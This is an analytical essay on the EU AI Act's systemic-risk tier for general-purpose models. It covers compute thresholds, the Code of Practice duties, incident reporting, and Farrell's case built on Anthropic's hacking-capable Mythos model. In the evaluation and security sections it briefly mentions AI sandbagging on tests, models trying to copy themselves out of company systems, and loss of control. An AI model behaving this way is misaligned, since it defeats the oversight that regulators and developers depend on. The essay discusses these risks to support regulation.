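# Jimmy Farrell's case for the EU AI Act's systemic-risk tier for general-purpose AI models

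## Which AI models the law puts in the systemic-risk tier

Jimmy Farrell is a policy specialist who works on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Farrell first worked on the Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection committee (IMCO), and is now EU AI Policy Co-Lead at Pour Demain, a technology policy think tank. Farrell's contributor page at Tech Policy Press also lists public affairs consultancy on digital and fintech policy, and Farrell's OECD page lists membership of its expert group on AI incidents.

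Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, but Farrell writes about its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many different products. Every provider of such a model (the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market) has some duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Farrell defends these extra duties in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), arguing that the capabilities of the most advanced models create risks to whole societies and that decisions about such models belong under public oversight. His argument supports the law as written only if the law picks out roughly the right models.

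### How the tier entered the Act

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It set strict rules for software that screens job applicants, for example, but not for spam filters. Risto Uuk traces how that changed in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and helped shape the provisions in question, so this is a participant's account.

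The institute and other groups warned in the public consultation of August 2021 that the proposal did not account for models that spanned its categories. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested treating these models separately, and the French presidency developed the idea in 2022. What had been a drafting problem became a political issue after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included a tiered regime for what people then called foundation models. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

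*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that lawmakers could have left responsibility with the companies that build finished products, since a model does nothing until someone connects it to an interface. (The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank; Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters but have no responsibility for its contents.) Product builders objected that they could not answer for risks inside somebody else's model, and model developers said the same about products they had not built. Lawmakers did not want to leave the two sides blaming each other. They also believed that some risks come from the model itself, whatever anyone uses it for, and the systemic-risk tier depends on that belief.

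### What "systemic risk" means

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products that companies build on the model.

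The word "specific" narrows the definition a good deal. If a mid-range model can cause a certain kind of damage as effectively as the best model, that damage is hard to call systemic risk in the Act's sense, however serious it is.

Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Farrell relies on this recital, quoting its passage on cyber capabilities and its statement that the risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model".

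In finance, "systemic risk" means a cascade inside a system, as when one bank fails and pulls down others. Carey (2025) observes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act's version is much wider, because it also covers harm that arises when a model interacts with society. This could include a cyberattack on a hospital network, even though the attack involves no collapse of the AI sector. The Act's term is probably best understood as large-scale harm from frontier capabilities, rather than in the sense familiar from the 2008 financial crisis.

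### Articles 51 and 52, step by step

A model can enter the tier in two ways. Article 51(1)(a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to judge with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Article 51(1)(b) covers models that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that which models qualify may change over time, as the state of the art moves and as society adapts to more advanced models.

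Capabilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers added a compute presumption in Article 51(2). The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the threshold applies to the total over all of training. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth as much, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

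Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the tier because of the model's specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the argument can succeed only "exceptionally". If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the tier.

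The Commission can also place a model below the compute threshold in the tier by designating it, either on its own initiative or after a non-binding "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. According to Uuk, the panel has 60 independent experts, drawn largely from academia, public research and civil society, and its rules bar ties to AI providers. The formal power to designate belongs to the Commission as a whole, while its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, gathers and assesses the evidence.

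Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters, meaning the adjustable values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
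- reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment, but only with new and detailed reasons and no sooner than six months after the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it current.

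Article 51(3) also lets the Commission change the thresholds, including the one at 10^25, and add to the benchmarks without a new law. It does this through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers granted in the Act. Parliament or the Council can block them.

In a 2026 article, Farrell writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, would fall in the tier because of its capabilities. Farrell mentions neither the compute threshold nor designation. The argument could therefore still hold if the threshold were changed or even abolished, as long as someone can establish what a model is able to do.

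### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models a rule of thumb gets close enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes roughly four more operations.

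A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens uses an estimated 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

By the same formula, the larger model passes 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training, while the smaller model would need about 24 trillion. The larger model's developer chose its parameter count and number of training tokens in advance, and so could have known before training began that the model would pass the threshold.

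The formula covers only the main training run. Carey notes that the legal count is cumulative and also includes fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and the generation of synthetic training data. The 70-billion-parameter model is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, so heavy later training could push it over.

A company that modifies somebody else's model faces a separate test. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Meyers and colleagues describe them, it normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger model above, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning projects use.

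### How good a filter is compute?

There are two arguments for using compute to decide which models belong in the tier. The first is that regulators can know the figure early, calculating it takes only arithmetic, and outsiders can check it. The second is that more compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong goals. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more. Meyers and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, set out this second argument fairly before they criticise it. Each step in the argument is plausible, but none is guaranteed to hold.

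CERRE objects that the threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that law should regulate what a technology does rather than how it is built. Once a number stands in for the real concern, companies and officials focus on the number, and some companies will try to game it. Progress also increasingly comes from techniques other than scale. The clearest example is distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one and gains much of its performance with a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines treat the small model as part of the large one's lifecycle only if the same provider made both. A rival could therefore distil the 405-billion-parameter model into one trained with well under 10^25 FLOP, which might keep many of the original's dangers without triggering the presumption.

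The best reply is that compute only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and the Act also allows designation of dangerous models that take little compute to train. Meyers and colleagues concede a fair amount here, so the dispute can be read as largely about how long to keep the threshold. They write that it helped to get the Act under way, and they expect it to become less useful as the AI Office gains experience, because there will probably be few enough providers to examine case by case.

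They also suggest the number of users as another simple threshold, which would be neutral between technologies and harder to game. It seems less useful than compute as an early warning, because user numbers only exist after release. Anthropic gave Mythos, the model that worries Farrell, to a select group of companies instead of releasing it publicly, so a user threshold would have missed it.

The compute threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, raised this problem in a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the extra duties, but they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Carey put the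 number of such models at around 25 in 2025. The definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier, while the threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. As training runs that were exceptional in 2023 become ordinary, providers well behind the leaders fall into a tier meant for the leaders.

The chairs suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, exploring thresholds that take account of capabilities, and publishing enforcement priorities limited to risks at the frontier. Even with a faster process, providers would still have to show that their model is an exception, because Article 52(2) uses the word "exceptionally". Raising the threshold is simpler, but more distilled models could then fall below it, so the Commission would have to be more willing to designate models that don't meet the threshold.

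Some groundwork exists for judging models by measures other than training compute. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts. One covers training-compute thresholds. The others cover how to tell whether a model is general-purpose, when a modified model counts as a new one, how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can contribute, and whether a model's reach should count as a criterion. The work also informed the Commission's guidelines, where the Commission, discussing the lower 10^23 threshold, calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable approach for now. The studies propose methods for assessing capabilities and reach, but they do not by themselves change which models are in the tier.

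### Is "systemic risk" too vague to be law?

Carey has a deeper objection, which would remain even with a perfect threshold. The definition is circular in time: high-impact capabilities are whatever the best models can do now, so the category has no fixed content. Annex XIII gives criteria without weights, and does not make clear whether all of them must count. The 10^25 figure tells a provider that it is in the tier but nothing about which harm it is supposed to prevent. That content has to come from elsewhere, mostly from the Code of Practice, and the developers themselves took part in the drafting process. For Carey the Act has therefore turned scientific uncertainty into a permanent legal condition. (Carey still thinks regulation of these models is essential.)

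Carey gives an example from EU fisheries law. Lawmakers regulated the mesh size of fishing nets on the theory that letting small fish escape would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned the theory because taking the large fish left a poorer breeding stock. Compute thresholds could likewise be precise but rest on a mistake.

Parts of this criticism go too far. Carey writes that the threshold wrongly assumes models below it to be free of systemic risk, but lawmakers would have had no reason to create designation if they had assumed that. The moving definition is also deliberate. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities from 2023 would have been out of date before the duties applied in August 2025, and Uuk defends the regime as one that officials can update without a new law. Recital 110 also names hazards in fairly concrete terms, though it does not rank them.

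The point about Annex XIII's vagueness is harder to answer. A provider below the compute threshold has no good way to predict whether the Commission will designate its model, and the Commission has few fixed criteria for defending a contested decision. This matters particularly for Farrell's case because it rests on capabilities, the least settled part of the test. The vagueness does little harm when a model is clearly ahead of its competitors, because any sensible reading puts it in the tier. The difficult cases are models slightly behind the frontier, where a provider and the AI Office could disagree in good faith about the same evaluations.

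## The extra duties and Farrell's explanation of the Code of Practice, 2024–2025

Article 55(1) of the Act gives providers of models in the systemic-risk tier four duties on top of those that every provider has. They must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track, document and report serious incidents
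- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The Act doesn't specify how long testing should last or how many days a provider has to report an incident. Those details are in the Code of Practice. Farrell explained the Code in a blog post that first appeared in July 2024 and was updated as the drafting went on. Afek Shamir, a fellow at Pour Demain, co-wrote the October 2024 version, and Tekla Emborg co-wrote the version updated in August 2025. The post is almost entirely explanatory, and it lists the four duties in a few words each without arguing for them.

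### Why the Code exists and what signing it changes

Farrell and Shamir (2024), in *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, present the Code as a temporary measure until harmonised standards are ready. These standards are technical documents from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and companies usually follow them to show that they comply with EU product law. Writing one can take up to three years, and longer for a subject this technical. The duties for general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025, but in October 2024 the Commission had not yet drafted its request for standards on them. Farrell and Shamir expected none before August 2027. They also thought the Code would probably become the basis for the standards, so its contents may remain in use after the standards replace it.

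Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models in the systemic-risk tier. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which had more than 1,400 participants by the European Commission's count. Providers also had their own workshops with these experts. According to Farrell and Shamir, the Commission justified the workshops by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code.

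The explainer overstates what a provider gains by following the Code. Farrell and Shamir write that compliance will give providers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume the provider is obeying the law. Under Article 55(2), only harmonised standards have that effect. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence.

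The explainer's closest thing to an argument for signing is its warning that providers who don't follow the Code will have to prove compliance in other ways, "possibly more burdensome and time-consuming". Its example is X, formerly Twitter, which left the EU's code on disinformation and then faced pressure to comply by other means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) largely supports the warning. Non-signatories have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it promised to treat those with early gaps as acting in good faith, since some measures take time to put in place. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

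The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not among them. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

### Model evaluation

Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, using methods such as question sets, benchmarks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and studies of how much the model helps a person with a dangerous task. They must also do open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions can reveal only what its writers thought to ask about. The Future of Life Institute hosts the chapter's full text.

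Much of the detail concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model can score low because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Testers therefore have to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and they have to give the model the tools it would have in normal use. They also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Where appropriate, evaluation teams get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal reveals little about what the model knows.

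The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. Providers then send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the results and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the samples to check whether a test measured what the provider thinks it measured.

### Who should run the tests?

The most contested question in the drafting was whether people outside the company had to do some of this testing. The Act is open to interpretation on this, since recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, would have required outside assessment, which industry bodies called burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

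Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for keeping the requirement. Their position statement, published by the think tank Interface, proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They compared internal testing to students writing and grading their own exams, and pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks for syringes and boilers. Their economic argument was that a car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up building on a large company's model has to accept the model as it is. An independent assessment would give the start-up information it has no power to demand.

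*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed that the Code only encourage outside assessment, and only when three conditions were met: the model poses risks beyond those of existing models in the tier, the provider lacks the expertise to assess them, and the provider can find someone qualified. The paper argued that the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, so requiring external testing would go beyond the law. It also argued that there were few competent assessors and no settled way to judge whether their tests were valid.

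Under the final text, signatories must use independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The second is for a provider that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. That provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

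This compromise is much closer to Interface's position than to industry's. Outside evaluation is the default, and the 20 business days match the four weeks Soder and Oueslati proposed. The second exemption accommodates industry's practical objection that there are too few assessors. If providers often have to use it, industry was right about the shortage, at least for now.

The legal objection is weaker than it looks, because the Code is voluntary and a provider can comply in another way. It still has some force, because the Commission expects non-signatories to measure themselves against the Code, so its requirements put pressure on companies that never accepted them.

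Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, but the chapter has no accreditation scheme. Evaluators must be independent of the provider, but the provider chooses them and explains the choice in its Model Report. The chapter does more to support research after release. Providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, must not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

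Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, welcomed the requirement for outside evaluation. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, wanted a stronger requirement. Farrell and Shamir wrote their version of the explainer before the third draft and took no side.

### Assessing risks and deciding whether to proceed

Evaluations feed into a wider process. The provider identifies the systemic risks from its model, analyses each one, and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. Every signatory has to consider four named risks:

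- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

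Providers must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to democratic processes. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, compared the list with company practice and found that no company's framework covered all four risks comprehensively at the time. Anthropic's was incomplete on cyber offence and did not address manipulation, while Meta's left out loss of control.

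For each named risk, the provider defines risk tiers in advance. These tiers are levels within the company's own framework and are separate from the legal systemic-risk tier. They must be measurable, be based on capabilities, and include at least one level that the model has not reached. A company might define one level as helping a trained chemist and a higher one as guiding a beginner through the whole process, and then specify the safeguards required at each level.

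The provider may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that missed what the model can do. Otherwise it has to take measures such as delaying the release, restricting access or withdrawing a model already on sale. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the provider does not need the Office's approval to release the model, so this is not pre-market authorisation.

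The obvious weakness is that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concedes this but sees value in fixing the criteria beforehand, since a provider then cannot quietly relax them just before a launch. This does constrain providers, though they can still set lenient limits from the start. Papadatos contrasts letting companies set their own limits with aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI models nearly that precisely, so a common numerical limit would be hard to justify or check.

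Papadatos also argues that the Code doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own research, because the Act regulates models on the EU market. This gap matters most for loss of control, because a company may give such a model wide access to its own systems.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for this, which start on the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. They start even if the provider only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

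| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A breach must be reported sooner than a death, even though a death is the graver harm, probably because a breach can spread before the authorities hear about it.

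The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The industry paper had asked the drafters to drop near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. The final Code has no separate deadline for them, but providers must include relevant patterns of near misses in reports on actual incidents.

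On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents. Its fields follow the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template is separate from an earlier draft template for high-risk AI systems, whose providers report to national authorities under Article 73. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) excludes reports under Article 55 and aims to align with the OECD's reporting framework where possible.

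That framework came out of the OECD expert group to which Farrell belongs. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists him among more than 40 people who contributed to it. It doesn't record who contributed what, so its views cannot be attributed to him.

The authors compared four existing systems for describing AI systems, AI incidents and product recalls, which gave them 88 possible criteria. They kept 29, of which seven are mandatory:

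- a title
- a description
- the AI system's link to the incident
- information about the person reporting
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The OECD framework is broader than the Code. Anyone can use it to report an incident, including a user or a victim, and it also covers hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. But it does not create a legal duty to report. The Code's reports come from the provider, which can see the model's records but may have reasons to play an incident down. An outside report could therefore reveal something the provider missed or left out.

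### Protecting the model from theft

The cybersecurity duty requires providers to protect their models from attackers. Providers address a model's own ability to carry out cyberattacks separately, when they assess systemic risks. A model that is bad at hacking could still need protection because it can provide detailed information about biological weapons. If a model is good at hacking, a security failure increases the danger of cyberattacks, because thieves can use the model without the provider's filters or monitoring.

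Signatories set a Security Goal, in which they name the attackers they intend to keep out. These must include at least insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. Insiders include the model itself, since it might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. The Code describes an outside group of this kind as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack tools. Providers must add any other attackers they expect, which for a leading company would presumably include foreign intelligence services.

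The measures include encryption, a register of every device that holds a copy of the model, limits on physical access to data centres, background checks on staff, and regular break-in attempts by friendly hackers. A provider is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### A worked example

Suppose a signatory discovers on 1 June that an intruder copied the weights of its best model in March. The weights are the model's parameters, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without the provider.

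The Code classes unauthorised access to weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has yet used the weights to cause harm. The first report is due by 6 June, five days after the discovery. Weekends presumably count, because the Code specifies "business days" for some other deadlines but not for this one. If the provider reports on 6 June and the incident remains open, an update is due by 4 July. If the thieves use the model to disable a power grid, causing serious and irreversible disruption, the provider must report this within two days of learning that the model was involved.

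The other three duties apply as well. The provider has to find out how the intruder got in and whether its protection was adequate, though a theft alone does not prove it was inadequate. It must reassess the systemic risks, because its original case for release probably assumed that its filters would stay in place. That may require new evaluations of what the model can do without its safeguards. Withdrawing the product from sale would not recover the stolen copy. The Code allows for this by treating an incident as resolved once the provider has remedied the harm "if possible" and has assessed and mitigated the related systemic risks.

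The duties of a company that has not signed the Code are less clear. The Act's own definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but it does not mention stolen weights. The company could argue that it does not have to report a theft that causes no further harm. The Commission could reply that the theft is itself serious harm to property, or that the company needs an equally good way of dealing with the danger.

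## Farrell's argument from Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Farrell moved from explaining the rules to arguing for them on 24 April 2026, seventeen days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Farrell argued that its arrival showed lawmakers had been right to expect this kind of danger when they wrote rules for general-purpose models.

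### What Mythos could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used the model for a few weeks and found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic then shared the model for defensive work with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to eventually offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards.

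Those are the company's own figures. The main independent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that the exercise would take a human 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

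Mythos completed 22 steps on average across the ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that lead came from the three attempts Mythos finished, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The seven failures must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus's average.

Farrell correctly reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, but he leaves out the success rate and the conditions. The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, performance was still improving when the runs reached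 their limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger token budget could expect better results.

### The argument in steps

Farrell moves from this one model to a programme for the EU:

1. Large-scale systemic risks from AI have arrived, and they will almost certainly get much worse.
2. The UK reacted fast. Its institute published test results within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the government wrote an open letter to business leaders. But the UK depends on the "voluntary goodwill" of the companies.
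3. The EU has binding law. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks, and the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle, so the AI Office can gain some oversight before release if the company plans to deploy the model in the EU.
4. The EU should therefore add British-style expertise to its legal powers, and later require public approval before companies release the most capable models.

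Test results soon supported the prediction in the first step. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a simulation of an industrial control system, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first exercise could be partly luck, but solving a simulation that no model had solved before is harder to attribute to chance.

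Whether the risks have "arrived" depends on what counts as a risk. The Act's definition includes reasonably foreseeable harm, so a model can pose a systemic risk before anyone has been hurt. The British results are decent evidence of such a risk, but much weaker evidence that a disaster is close. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, quotes Hans de Vries, a former management board member of the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, who expected a few painful years and then a net benefit for defenders. Farrell could accept all of this, because a few painful years are a good reason to want oversight.

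### Could the AI Office have acted before release?

In April 2026 the AI Office could not force Anthropic to do anything about Mythos. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the duties applied from August 2025, but that the main powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. These are the powers to demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines. The Commission could already designate a model for the systemic-risk tier. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS saw little doubt that Mythos would qualify, but thought designation unlikely to be productive.

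Anthropic briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, and was in regular contact with the AI Office as a signatory of the Code. Like the British, the EU therefore depended on goodwill for more than three months after Farrell's article, but it got less than they did. Farrell doesn't mention the August date, which makes the EU's position in April look stronger than it was.

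His legal claim is narrower and better supported. He writes that the Act applies "as early as the pre-training phase for models planned for the EU market". In its guidelines, the European Commission starts the lifecycle at the large pre-training run, the main round of training that builds a model's general abilities, and expects providers in the tier to assess and mitigate systemic risks from then on. The duty to notify can arise even earlier, because the Commission tells developers to estimate their training compute before that run begins. When the duties began in August 2025, the Commission expected notifications even from companies that were only planning to train such a model for the EU market.

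The trouble is that a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free. A company that has trained a model but supplied it to nobody in Europe is not yet a provider. A court could therefore uphold the early duty to notify, because Article 52 plainly covers models that have yet to reach the threshold, but hold that the duties to evaluate and mitigate do not apply before launch. The company would still have to do the work in advance to be ready on launch day, but the AI Office could not enforce those duties until then. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Anthropic could also invoke the Act's exemption for research before release.

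Mythos Preview was a hard case for Farrell's reading because Anthropic had no plan to release it generally. Its successor was a much easier case because Anthropic released it to the public, as Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and selected partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. If Mythos Preview and Fable 5 came from one pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as a single model, and Mythos Preview would have been an early stage of a product later sold in Europe. The AI Office would have had to ask Anthropic whether the two shared a run, and until August it could not compel an answer.

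A limited release can also count as placing a model on the market. The Commission's examples include first offering a model in the EU through an API (a connection that lets customers' software use the model) or copying it onto a customer's own machines, with no minimum number of customers. They also include some internal uses, such as running a model for processes essential to a service for others. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* raises this last possibility for Mythos. Applying it to an American partner that uses Mythos to check its own software for flaws seems too broad a reading, even if the partner sells that software in Europe.

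### Staff, pay and outside evaluators

The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch, according to The Decoder. Farrell wants the EU to build something comparable, and most of his proposals concern hiring. The UK sped up recruitment and offered technical experts double the normal civil service salary by booking the cost as research and development. Farrell wants the Commission to explore similar solutions and to offer permanent contracts. The AI Office's technology specialists have contracts that come up for renewal every year and last six years at most. The Commission cannot remove the six-year limit alone, because it is in the EU's staff rules, which only Parliament and the Council can change.

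He also wants the office's experts to have direct access to the private offices of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen when AI capabilities jump suddenly. That would cost little and need no new law. Ideally, von der Leyen and national leaders would also have their own AI advisers, as the British prime minister does.

Published figures for the AI Office's staff vary with what they include. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by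 Pour Demain, Farrell's think tank, that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

When Farrell wrote, the office had been looking for a Lead Scientific Adviser since late 2024. He attributed the vacancy to the heavy responsibility of the role, but his own complaints about pay and contracts suggest a more ordinary explanation. The Decoder adds that candidates accept other jobs because recruitment takes so long. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

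Farrell counts outside help among the EU's strengths, in particular a €9 million tender for third-party evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the tender is worth €9,080,000 and has six lots. Four cover the risks named in the Code, a fifth covers sociotechnical risks, and the sixth funds software to test models that act as agents. For each type of risk, contractors are to run workshops on how harm could occur, build evaluation tools and monitor the risk over time.

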